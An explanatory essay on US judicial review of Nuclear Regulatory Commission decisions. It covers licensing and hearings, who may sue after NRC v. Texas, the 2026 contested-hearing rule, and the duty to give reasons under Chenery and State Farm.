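# Judicial review of nuclear safety decisions and the duty to give reasons

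## What does a nuclear regulator decide, and what can a court review?

In judicial review of a nuclear safety decision, a court examines whether the regulator acted lawfully, and gave adequate reasons, when it approved or refused something. The court does not make the decision again. In American law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, decides whether a reactor is safe, and the court does not rule on that question. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both licensed reactors and promoted nuclear power. Congress ended this double role by giving regulation to the NRC, a new agency headed by five commissioners.

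Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, with few exceptions, nobody may possess or run a reactor without a licence. A construction permit lets a company build a plant. An operating licence lets the company run it for up to forty years, and each renewal can extend that by up to twenty. Renewals are now a good part of the NRC's work. At the end of 2024, 85 of the country's 94 operating reactors had already had their licences renewed at least once, according to *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these disputes. The NRC also amends licences, exempts particular plants from particular requirements, and writes the general rules that all applicants must meet.

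### One application, from filing to court

A company applying for a construction permit for a reactor submits a safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, this report describes the design and site, analyses hypothetical accidents, and explains which features of the plant would prevent them or reduce their effects. The company also submits an assessment of the plant's environmental impact. The NRC's staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then examine the site's geology and population, the design, the plant's expected behaviour in an accident, the emergency plans, and whether the company is technically qualified to run the plant. They record their conclusions in a safety evaluation report.

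A second group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has traditionally checked the staff's work by reviewing every application to build or operate a plant. The Atomic Energy Act established the committee as an independent body. On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

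Alongside the safety review, staff study the plant's environmental effects. They publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments from other agencies and the public, and issue a final version that responds to them.

The word "hearing" covers two very different events in nuclear licensing. The Act requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects, and lawyers call this the mandatory hearing. Congress introduced it in 1957 to make the process more open, because the AEC was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. For years the commissioners held it at the end of the process to check their own staff's review, and the public had no part in it. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a 2026 policy that makes the mandatory hearing a public meeting near the proposed site, about thirty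 days after the staff accept the application. Members of the public can speak for up to five minutes each, and the staff answer what they can.

The NRC made this format possible by deleting some required findings, meaning written statements of what the agency concluded on each question it had to decide. The requirement went back to *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the AEC could not keep environmental issues out of its licensing hearings. The AEC responded by listing environmental findings that the presiding official had to make in each hearing. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule in force since 15 May, removed the list. The agency argued that the Act requires a hearing but doesn't prescribe any findings or format, and that *Calvert Cliffs* had only required the AEC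 to treat environmental issues the same way as safety issues. The NRC must still make safety and security findings before it issues a permit, but it no longer ties them to the mandatory hearing. A judge who wants to know why the NRC approved a plant will therefore have to look in the staff's reports and the licensing decision.

A contested hearing is much closer to a trial. It takes place only if somebody with a sufficient stake in the matter puts forward a contention, a specific objection to the application, and the agency admits it. A licensing board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members then takes evidence and decides the point. Under an NRC rule that took effect on 3 December 2026, these hearings follow a timetable and begin as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. The standards for getting a licence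 have not changed, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In the most complex class of case, the board has 135 days to reach its initial decision, and the target date for completing the hearing is 262 days after the hearing notice, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026). Most proceedings should finish in 11 to 13.5 months. Contested hearings are uncommon. Gayed reports an NRC estimate that about fifteen proceedings a year will attract a hearing request and roughly a third of those will get as far as evidence.

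A party that loses before the board has twenty days to ask the commissioners to review the decision. Once the agency has finished, the losing party can petition a federal court of appeals without going through a trial court first. The judges hear no witnesses and normally consider only the record, meaning the evidence and documents the agency had when it decided.

If the company gets its permit and builds the plant, it must then apply for an operating licence. It submits a final safety analysis report, and the regulator's staff carry out a new evaluation. A hearing is no longer mandatory at this stage, but people whose interests the licence might affect can still ask for one. Since 1989, the company has also been able to apply for a combined licence, which authorises construction and sets the conditions for operation in a single document.

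### How safe, and how sure

Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Judicial Review and Administrative Procedure* subchapter, sets the central standard for the safety review. An applicant for an operating licence must supply enough information for the NRC to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection or put a number on it.

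Courts have filled in some of the detail, most fully in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a dispute over "backfitting", which means ordering changes to a plant that is already licensed. Judge Mikva, writing for the court, read the Act as having two tiers. On the first, the NRC must determine which precautions adequate protection requires and impose them on everyone, regardless of cost. Because adequate protection is not absolute protection, a plant could always be made safer. On the second tier, the NRC may order these further improvements, and may weigh their cost against their benefit.

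The NRC's 1985 rule on backfitting allowed the agency to order a change only if the gain in safety was substantial and justified the cost. The rule made exceptions for changes needed to avoid "undue risk", a term the NRC uses interchangeably with a lack of adequate protection. But in the explanation it published with the rule, the NRC said that the exceptions did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk. This left room for cost to influence the decision about where adequate protection begins. The court vacated (cancelled) the rule. The NRC rewrote it to remove the ambiguity, and the same court upheld the new version two years later, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records.

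Adequate protection describes how safe the plant has to be. "Reasonable assurance", the other phrase that often appears, describes how confident the NRC has to be that the plant meets that requirement. The two are easy to confuse, and the NRC uses them together when it describes its own reviews, in which it looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

How much confidence the NRC needs also depends on the stage of the project, as the U.S. Supreme Court settled in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* in 1961. Labour unions had challenged a construction permit for a power reactor. The court of appeals agreed with them that the AEC had to make the same definitive finding of safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress had set up a step-by-step procedure, and that the AEC could issue the construction permit on a finding of reasonable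 assurance because it would still have to make a positive finding of adequate protection before the reactor could operate. Legally, a construction permit does not guarantee an operating licence, although a regulator may find it hard to refuse one once the plant is built.

The question is even narrower for a licence renewal. The NRC asks whether there is reasonable assurance that the plant will keep meeting its existing requirements and that the owner will manage the effects of ageing on its components.

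### Safety review and environmental review

The environmental review is required by a different statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Every federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor.

If the NRC's safety review cannot support a finding of adequate protection, the NRC must refuse the licence. NEPA, by contrast, is a "purely procedural statute", in the Supreme Court's words, which the D.C. Circuit repeated in *Beyond Nuclear*. It requires an agency to study and disclose the foreseeable effects of a proposed action and its alternatives, but the agency may then go ahead even if the effects are bad.

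Many of the leading court cases about nuclear power are NEPA cases, partly because the environmental statement has to cover accidents. Somebody who fears a meltdown can argue that the NRC misjudged the plant's safety, or that it failed to study properly how likely a meltdown is and what it would do. The second argument lets judges check a specific document against a list of what it should contain, without deciding whether the plant should run. But a win on that ground generally leads to more analysis, and the plant may still get its licence.

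### Making a rule and deciding a case

American agencies act in two main ways. In rulemaking, the agency sets a requirement for everybody in a class. It ordinarily publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and issues a final text with its responses. For example, the NRC proposed a rule on 2 April 2026 to let applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, received 136 comment submissions, and finalised the rule on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Purely procedural rules can skip the comment stage, and the NRC relied on that exception when it removed the hearing findings.

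In adjudication, the agency applies the requirements to a particular applicant. The contested hearing is the main example. There are few participants, the evidence concerns a particular plant, and the outcome is an order.

An issue that the NRC has settled by rule usually cannot be reopened in an individual case, so the route the agency takes matters a great deal to a challenger. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design by rule, and a company that later applies to build that design does not have to defend it again. The agency has done something similar with the environmental effects of renewing licences. Its generic environmental impact statement, first issued in 1996 and last revised in 2024, identifies 80 issues and resolves 59 of them for all plants. Each of the 59 is a generic finding, a conclusion that the NRC reaches once and relies on in later licensing decisions. This avoids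 a great deal of repetition, but a person living near a plant may have to challenge a rule years before the plant's own renewal comes up.

### What the judges ask

*Beyond Nuclear*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 21 July 2026, concerned one of those generic findings. The NRC had concluded that the environmental impact of severe accidents, the kind that badly damage a reactor's core, was "small" during a renewed licence. It had weighted the consequences by their probability, so even a disaster could count as a small expected harm if it was unlikely enough. Its new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the deliberately high ones it had used in 1996.

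Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, said the NRC had not properly considered how ageing components and a changing climate might make accidents more likely. The court denied their petition under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how agencies decide and how courts review them. That standard requires reasoned decision-making. The judges asked whether the NRC had considered the important aspects of the problem and reasonably answered the groups' comments, and did not estimate the odds of an accident themselves. The NRC had pointed to its programmes for managing ageing and explained that its risk estimate would need to rise more than a hundredfold before the conclusion came into doubt. The groups did not dispute that margin, and nobody in the case offered an estimate suggesting that worse storms could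 raise the risk that much.

The NRC won because the judges held that it had explained its decision well enough, given the record before it and the objections these challengers raised. They did not rule that old reactors are safe.

A court can rule against the NRC without finding that a plant is unsafe. In 1986 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against the agency over Diablo Canyon, a California plant that wanted to expand its storage pools for used fuel. The NRC had authorised the change without first holding a public hearing that local opponents had requested, and the court found that this broke the agency's own regulations, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The pools might still have been safe. In the backfitting case, too, the judges struck down the NRC's policy on cost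 without deciding whether any plant in the country needed a new part.

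## Who may take a nuclear decision to court?

Most people who object to a nuclear decision never get a ruling on it. Whether they can get one depends largely on the kind of decision and on what they did while the NRC was making it.

The usual route to court is the Hobbs Act of 1950, formally the Administrative Orders Review Act, which covers the NRC and several other agencies. It gives federal courts of appeals exclusive jurisdiction and allows a "party aggrieved" by a final order to petition one of them within sixty days. The petitioner can file in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where it lives or has its main office.

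An order is final once the agency has finished with the matter, and a person is aggrieved if the order harms them. The meaning of "party" has been harder to settle. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that writing to the NRC to oppose a licence isn't enough to make someone a party.

### The waste store in West Texas

The case began with a licence that the NRC issued in 2021. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, it allowed a private company, Interim Storage Partners, to store spent nuclear fuel in Andrews County, Texas, for forty years. Spent fuel, which a reactor has used up, stays dangerously radioactive for a very long time. The United States has no permanent repository for it, so most of it sits at the plants that produced it.

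Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil and gas interests in the area, both opposed the store. They argued that Congress had allowed this kind of storage only at reactor sites or at federally owned facilities. Texas commented on the NRC's draft environmental impact statement but never asked to join the licensing hearing. Fasken did ask, and the NRC turned it down because it found none of Fasken's contentions admissible. Fasken challenged that refusal in the D.C. Circuit and lost.

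Texas and Fasken then petitioned the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, to review the licence itself. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the court held that they could challenge an *ultra vires* action, one beyond the agency's legal powers, whether or not they were parties. It also held that the NRC had no authority to license the store. Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court decides interim storage case on procedural grounds* explains that the D.C. and Tenth Circuits disagreed with the Fifth Circuit about the NRC's authority. The Supreme Court took the case.

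In the Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025), six justices ruled for the NRC. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the Atomic Energy Act to decide who counts as a party. The Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing to any person who requests one and whose interest the proceeding may affect, and to admit that person as a party. The majority concluded that the only parties to a licensing proceeding are the applicant and anyone who has successfully intervened. Texas had commented on the environmental statement but had never tried to intervene, so it was not a party. Fasken had tried to intervene and failed, and the majority held that it was not a party either.

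The remaining issue was the Fifth Circuit's exception. The majority accepted that courts can sometimes stop an agency from acting outside its powers even when no statute provides for review, but it kept the exception very narrow. The agency must have violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and the challenger must have had no other adequate way to get to court. Almost any complaint that an agency broke the law can be reworded as a complaint that it exceeded its powers, so a broad exception would have made the Hobbs Act's limits pointless. Texas and Fasken also had another way to get to court, because they could seek to intervene and, if the NRC refused, ask a court to review the refusal.

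Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought both challengers were parties because they had taken part in the agency's process, Texas by commenting on the environmental statement and Fasken by trying to intervene. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) reports that Gorsuch criticised the majority's reading as mechanical box-checking, and observes that the Court had deferred to the NRC's internal procedural rules. That deference is open to objection because the NRC wrote those rules itself, and the courts are supposed to review its decisions.

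The majority answered that a court can still check how the NRC applied those rules. It also pointed out that the rules allow late intervention for good cause, including by a state.

The Court did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage sites away from reactors. The majority's discussion of the question favoured the agency, and the law firm Pillsbury reads it as a clear sign of how those six justices would vote. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, points out that such remarks don't bind lower courts.

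### Getting a contention admitted

After *NRC v. Texas*, anyone who wants a court to review a reactor licence has to get into the NRC's hearing first. They need standing, which the NRC generally presumes for people who live within about fifty miles of the reactor. They also need at least one admissible contention, which is usually harder. The petitioner has to state the issue precisely, explain its basis, and show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding and matters to a finding the NRC must make. They must also supply supporting facts or expert opinion and identify the parts of the application they dispute. A claim that the reactor is too dangerous would fail, but a claim that the flood analysis uses rainfall data that stops in 1990, supported by a hydrologist's estimate of the difference, might succeed.

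The NRC therefore has a good deal of control over who can later take it to court. It writes the admission rules, its licensing boards apply them, and the commissioners hear the appeals. However, Gayed reports an NRC forecast that the agency will grant hearing requests in about 60% of the proceedings that attract them.

Someone who is refused admission to an NRC hearing can still petition a court of appeals, but only about the refusal. They must petition within sixty days of the agency's final decision to exclude them, which can come long before it issues the licence. The judges decide whether the NRC applied its admission rules reasonably. A challenger who wins usually gets another chance at a hearing, but the court does not rule on the reactor itself.

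Beyond Nuclear tried this over another waste store, which the company Holtec planned to build in New Mexico. It objected that Holtec's application included the possibility of storing federally owned fuel, which the law did not then allow. Holtec had agreed that this would be illegal unless Congress changed the law, so the NRC saw nothing to dispute and refused to admit the contention. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026. A federal court also dismissed a separate lawsuit in 2026 by opponents of restarting Palisades, a Michigan reactor that shut down in 2022.

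Speaking briefly at one of the public meetings that now serve as mandatory hearings probably won't make a neighbour a party, since even detailed written comments did not make Texas one.

### The 2026 hearing rule

The contested-hearing rule that took effect on 3 December 2026 affects access to court as well as speed, because it gives many challengers less time to prepare a contention. The rule sorts cases into three tracks, which Gayed describes as follows.

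| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion, counted from the hearing notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The most complex, such as a new reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Smaller power increases at existing plants, among others | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

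Boards must rule on a hearing request within 30 to 35 days of the final reply. They then have 110 days to decide the admitted contentions on the Focused track, or 135 days on the Standard track. They can extend these deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". Oral hearings are no longer the default, and the staff no longer have to compile a hearing file of relevant documents for the parties.

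The NRC gave its reasons in March in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposed version of the rule. It expected many more applications, and Congress and the President had told it to decide them faster. Its existing hearing timetable would usually overrun the new limits by a wide margin. That timetable allowed about nine months for the evidence stage, and Gayed quotes the agency as saying that the average case had taken "substantially longer". The NRC believed that the new deadlines would still give people a reasonable chance to raise disputes and boards enough time to resolve them. It kept independent boards in charge of the hearings because of their legal and technical expertise.

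Licensing lawyers had also complained about the old process. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) called it formalistic, lengthy and costly, and argued that many of its problems had little to do with any material safety or environmental issue. The NRC forecasts fairly modest savings. Gayed reports that annual spending on contested cases by applicants, petitioners and the agency would fall from $59.9 million to $46.5 million. An applicant would probably gain more from the shorter wait than from lower legal fees.

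The main objection to the deadlines is that they are harder on local groups than on applicants. An applicant may have spent years on its application before the filing period begins. On the Expedited track, a local group has thirty days to read the application, find an expert and draft a contention that meets every requirement. If the group misses the deadline or drafts the contention badly, it may be denied a hearing and, after *NRC v. Texas*, lose its chance to have a court review the licence.

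If hearings start before the staff finish their review, a challenger may also have to argue its case without knowing what the staff will conclude. To address this, the March proposal left time for two full rounds of hearings, so that a board could take up a new contention if new information emerged. But it also required anyone filing after a set date to meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for the delay, so that nobody could hold up a licence merely by filing one.

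The NRC softened its proposal after receiving 33 comment submissions. According to Gayed, it dropped plans to make petitioners present more of their evidence at the outset and to decide standing and admissibility in separate rounds. It added ten to twenty days to several deadlines for decisions, and people can still represent themselves. The test for admitting a contention stayed the same. Gayed, who writes for investors and favours the rule, concludes that it is "a clock, not a higher wall". This is accurate about the legal test, but the thirty-day limit may still keep out a group with no lawyer or expert on call.

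Even if a party reaches court, the project may already have progressed. Board decisions take effect immediately by default, as the NRC noted in its proposal, so the agency can issue a licence while an appeal is pending. To stop work in the meantime, the challenger has to persuade the agency or the court to grant a stay.

### Challenging a rule

A rule is easier to get before a court than a licence. The Hobbs Act applies to both and sets the same sixty-day deadline, but a rulemaking has no contentions for a board to admit. Courts of appeals have generally treated a person who commented on a proposed rule as a party to the rulemaking. A comment letter like the one that did not make Texas a party in a licensing case can therefore be enough to make its author a party to a rulemaking.

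The challenger still needs standing under Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes. The challenger must show an injury that the agency's action caused and that a court could remedy. The NRC did not contest standing in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the July 2026 case about accident risk at ageing plants. Courts must confirm standing even when it is uncontested, and Judge Garcia (2026) applied the test in about a page.

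Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club sued on behalf of their members. An organisation can do this if at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the organisation's purposes, and the individual members don't need to take part. Several members had signed declarations that they lived near affected plants and feared death, injury, or the loss of their homes in a severe accident. The court accepted exposure to that risk as an injury, without requiring proof that an accident had happened or was likely.

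Causation was less obvious, because the NRC's generic finding on accidents did not itself renew any licence. Garcia reasoned that the agency would rely on it in later renewals without analysing severe accidents again, so the members' injury was traceable to the finding. If the court vacated the finding, the NRC would have to reconsider it before using it, which might affect later licensing decisions. That possibility was enough to show that a court could provide a remedy.

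This relatively open route is available for sixty days. After that, a plant's neighbours can only ask the NRC to waive the rule for that plant, which requires special circumstances, or petition the agency to change the rule for everyone.

Reactor developers can also run into this deadline. In December 2024 Last Energy, a company that designs very small reactors, joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC in a federal trial court in Texas. They object to a rule from the 1950s that requires an NRC licence for practically every reactor, however small. They argue that Congress meant to require licences only for reactors that use enough nuclear material to matter for national security, or that could affect public health and safety. Before a court can consider that argument, the plaintiffs have to explain why the Hobbs Act doesn't require them to sue in a court of appeals, and why their challenge isn't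 decades late.

### When the NRC refuses to act

NRC rules let anyone ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. Two Supreme Court decisions, both issued on 20 March 1985, largely determine what happens if the agency refuses.

The Supreme Court held in *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* that challenges to orders in NRC licensing proceedings go straight to the courts of appeals, whether or not the agency has held a hearing. Joette Lorion had written to the NRC about safety at the Turkey Point plant in Florida and asked it to suspend the operating licence. The NRC treated the letter as a formal request and denied it without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit thought that without a hearing the case belonged in a trial court, which could gather evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed because sending some challenges to a trial court would mean two rounds of review, and a trial court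 isn't supposed to build a new record in any case. If the agency's record is too thin to support its decision, the reviewing court should normally send the matter back to the agency.

*Heckler v. Chaney* made such a challenge much less likely to succeed. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had never approved them for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its staff have more important work, and the Court thought judges were badly placed to second-guess those choices. It compared the agency to a prosecutor who decides not to bring charges.

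A challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute gives the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC wide discretion over enforcement, so courts of appeals have applied the presumption to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to order stronger protection against terrorism at Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. The NRC refused, and in 2004 the Second Circuit held that it could not review the refusal.

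The form of a request can determine whether a court will review the agency's response. If Riverkeeper had asked the NRC to write a new security rule for all plants and the agency had refused, a court could have reviewed the refusal, though very deferentially. Because the group asked for an order against one plant, the judges never considered whether the NRC's reasons were sound.

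## Where does the duty to give reasons come from?

In the Indian Point case, the judges never reached the NRC's reasons. When a court does review an agency's reasons, it needs to know what reasons the agency owed, and the APA only partly defines them. The statute has a few short provisions about particular kinds of decision, but no general requirement to explain every decision. The courts have built a broader duty around those provisions, starting three years before Congress passed the statute.

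### What the APA requires in writing

Section 553(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires an agency, after considering the public's comments, to include in the rules it adopts "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose". In practice these statements are often very long. Pierce (2026) explains in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the courts of appeals expect an agency to respond adequately to all well-supported criticism of its proposal.

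Section 555(e) requires an agency that denies a written application, petition or other request to promptly tell the person who made it and give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency can omit the statement if it is only affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. The section doesn't cover approvals, so it gives neighbours no right to reasons when a company gets a permit.

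Section 557(c) is much more demanding. The agency must state its findings and conclusions, "and the reasons or basis therefor", on every material issue of fact, law or discretion in the record. The parties can propose their own findings, and the record must show how the agency ruled on each one. But these requirements apply only where another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Morgan Lewis points out that hearings on uranium enrichment plants must be on the record. For reactors, the Atomic Energy Act requires only "a hearing", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that wording triggers section 557.

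Section 706 sets the standards courts use to review agency action but does not mention reasons. Courts must set aside agency action, findings and conclusions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". After a formal hearing, they must also check that substantial evidence supports the findings. They review the whole record, or the parts that a party cites, and the U.S. Code requires them to take account of "prejudicial error", which lets them overlook a mistake that made no difference.

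If an agency approves something without a formal hearing, the APA doesn't expressly require it to explain why. But a court still has to decide whether the approval was arbitrary, which is hard to do without knowing the agency's reasons. The courts therefore began requiring agencies to give them. According to *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Shedd and Cole, 2025), a court may check that a discretionary decision is reasonable and that the agency has adequately explained it.

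### The agency's own reasons

The central rule comes from a dispute about shares. In the late 1930s the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed approval to reorganise from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. While the SEC considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which the final plan would have turned into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on the condition that the managers give up those shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It based this condition on the rules that courts already applied to trustees.

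In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Frankfurter found that, contrary to the SEC's decision, the courts had never stopped managers from trading in their company's shares merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers then argued that the agency knew from long experience that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and can exploit it. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC had the power to act on that ground, but the Court sent the case back because the SEC hadn't done so.

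This is stricter than how appeal courts treat trial judges. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, an appeal court can supply the right reason and affirm, because it can decide the legal point itself. It can't do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and the jury hasn't found. Frankfurter thought an agency's policy judgment was like a fact reserved for the jury. Congress had given the SEC the job of deciding what was fair to investors, so a court that upheld the order on a ground the SEC had never adopted would be doing the SEC's job.

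Courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds other than those Congress gave, but they uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that distrust of agency lawyers is not the only basis for this rule.

Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough. He complained that the Court could make the agency "use more words" without making its purpose any clearer, and warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae". Later events partly support him. The SEC reconsidered the matter and reached the same result in 1945, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, so the managers lost after a four-year delay. But the SEC had now committed itself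 to a view about managers who trade during a reorganisation, which a court could test against the statute.

The 1947 opinion also required agencies to state their reasons clearly. A court should not have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action", or to extract a precise reason from a vague one.

### A better reason that comes too late

Suppose the NRC licenses a reactor beside a river where the worst credible flood would reach nine metres. It concludes that the plant has adequate protection against flooding because a levee upstream will hold the water back. A neighbour who was admitted as a party to the hearing petitions a court of appeals, citing a survey in the record according to which water would pour over the levee at seven metres.

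The NRC's lawyer concedes the point about the levee but argues that the plant is safe anyway because its emergency generators stand on a platform ten metres up. The engineering drawings, also in the record, confirm this. The lawyer may well be right, and a dry generator is probably a better safeguard than a levee some miles away.

The court still can't uphold the licence on that basis. Nobody with authority to issue the licence decided that the platform was enough. To decide that, the NRC would have to consider whether the cables and pumps would also stay dry, and whether anyone could deliver fuel to a plant surrounded by water. Congress gave those judgments to the NRC. If the judges accepted the lawyer's argument, they would be approving the flood protection themselves, with only a lawyer's word on the technical questions. They could overlook a harmless mistake, but this one isn't harmless,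 because the levee was the only reason the NRC gave.

The lawyer could defend the levee by explaining how the decision dealt with the survey, if it did. The lawyer could also point to a passage in which the NRC relied on the platform as a second safeguard. But the lawyer can't add a reason that the agency didn't have.

In this example, the finding is that the plant has adequate protection against flooding, the explanation is that the levee will hold, and the evidence is the survey, the drawings and whatever else the NRC had before it. A decision can go wrong at any of these points. The NRC might never reach a conclusion about flooding, or it might declare the plant safe without saying why. Here it made a finding and explained it, but the evidence contradicts the explanation. The drawings are good evidence for a different explanation, which the NRC never gave.

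An agency can succeed on a second attempt by changing only its explanation, as the SEC did. Nobody offered new evidence when the SEC reconsidered the case, according to *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, a 1946 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. The SEC won in 1947 on the facts it already had in 1943 because it had now explained why they mattered.

### Decisions without a hearing

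Two cases from the early 1970s extended these ideas to decisions that required no formal hearing. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had approved federal money for an interstate highway through a public park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and Volpe did not explain why the alternatives failed that test. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court construes Parkland Statutes and delineates role of courts* (1971) noted at the time that the case also clarified how courts should review discretionary decisions of any kind.

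The Supreme Court did not make Volpe produce formal findings, since no statute required them. But it rejected the affidavits the lower courts had relied on, which officials had written for the lawsuit, as after-the-fact rationalisations. It told the trial court to examine the full record that Volpe had when he decided. If that did not reveal his reasons, the trial court could require the officials involved to explain them.

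In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a very short explanation by the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks. The Comptroller had refused a group's application to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. After reconsidering the application, the Comptroller wrote that he was unable to "reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor" and listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. The court of appeals found this too unclear to review and ordered a trial with new evidence about the bank.

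The Supreme Court disagreed. The explanation may have been curt, but it gave the deciding reason, which was that the area already had enough banking services. A court had to judge that reason on the existing record. If the record did not support it, the court should vacate the decision and return it to the Comptroller, who could explain further if necessary. The Court also confirmed that the Comptroller did not have to make the detailed findings described in section 557, because no statute entitled the applicants to a hearing.

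A short explanation can therefore be lawful, but this is of limited help to a nuclear regulator. The Comptroller had to explain one economic judgment, whereas a reactor licence depends on many technical judgments, and a challenger can ask for the reason behind any that matters.

### Four ways to be arbitrary

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people who don't buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that sets car safety standards, estimated that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags.

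By 1981 the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts and leave them that way. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict much safety benefit. It didn't think an uncertain benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion, so it cancelled the requirement, and insurance companies sued.

All nine justices found a serious gap in this reasoning: NHTSA had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags instead. Rehnquist, dissenting in part in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, agreed that the agency had given "no explanation at all" on this point. Five justices also rejected its reasoning about the belts. A driver has to act to detach an automatic belt, so the laziness that keeps people from using ordinary belts would tend to keep automatic ones in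 place.

The Court listed four ways in which a rule would normally be arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The NRC would do this if it let a utility's costs influence its view of what adequate protection requires.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, as NHTSA did with airbags.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. The levee in the flood example is a case of this.
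- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

The agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court said it would still uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it could reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. It also repeated the *Chenery* rule that judges may not supply a reason the agency did not give.

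Here, unlike in *Chenery*, reconsideration led to a different outcome. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

### New policies, false reasons and late ones

NHTSA had changed its position soon after a presidential election. Rehnquist thought the election was a perfectly good reason for the agency to reconsider a programme's costs and benefits, as long as it stayed within the law. The majority said an agency cancelling a rule had to give a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what it might need if it had never acted. This left some doubt about whether a new policy needed better reasons than the old one.

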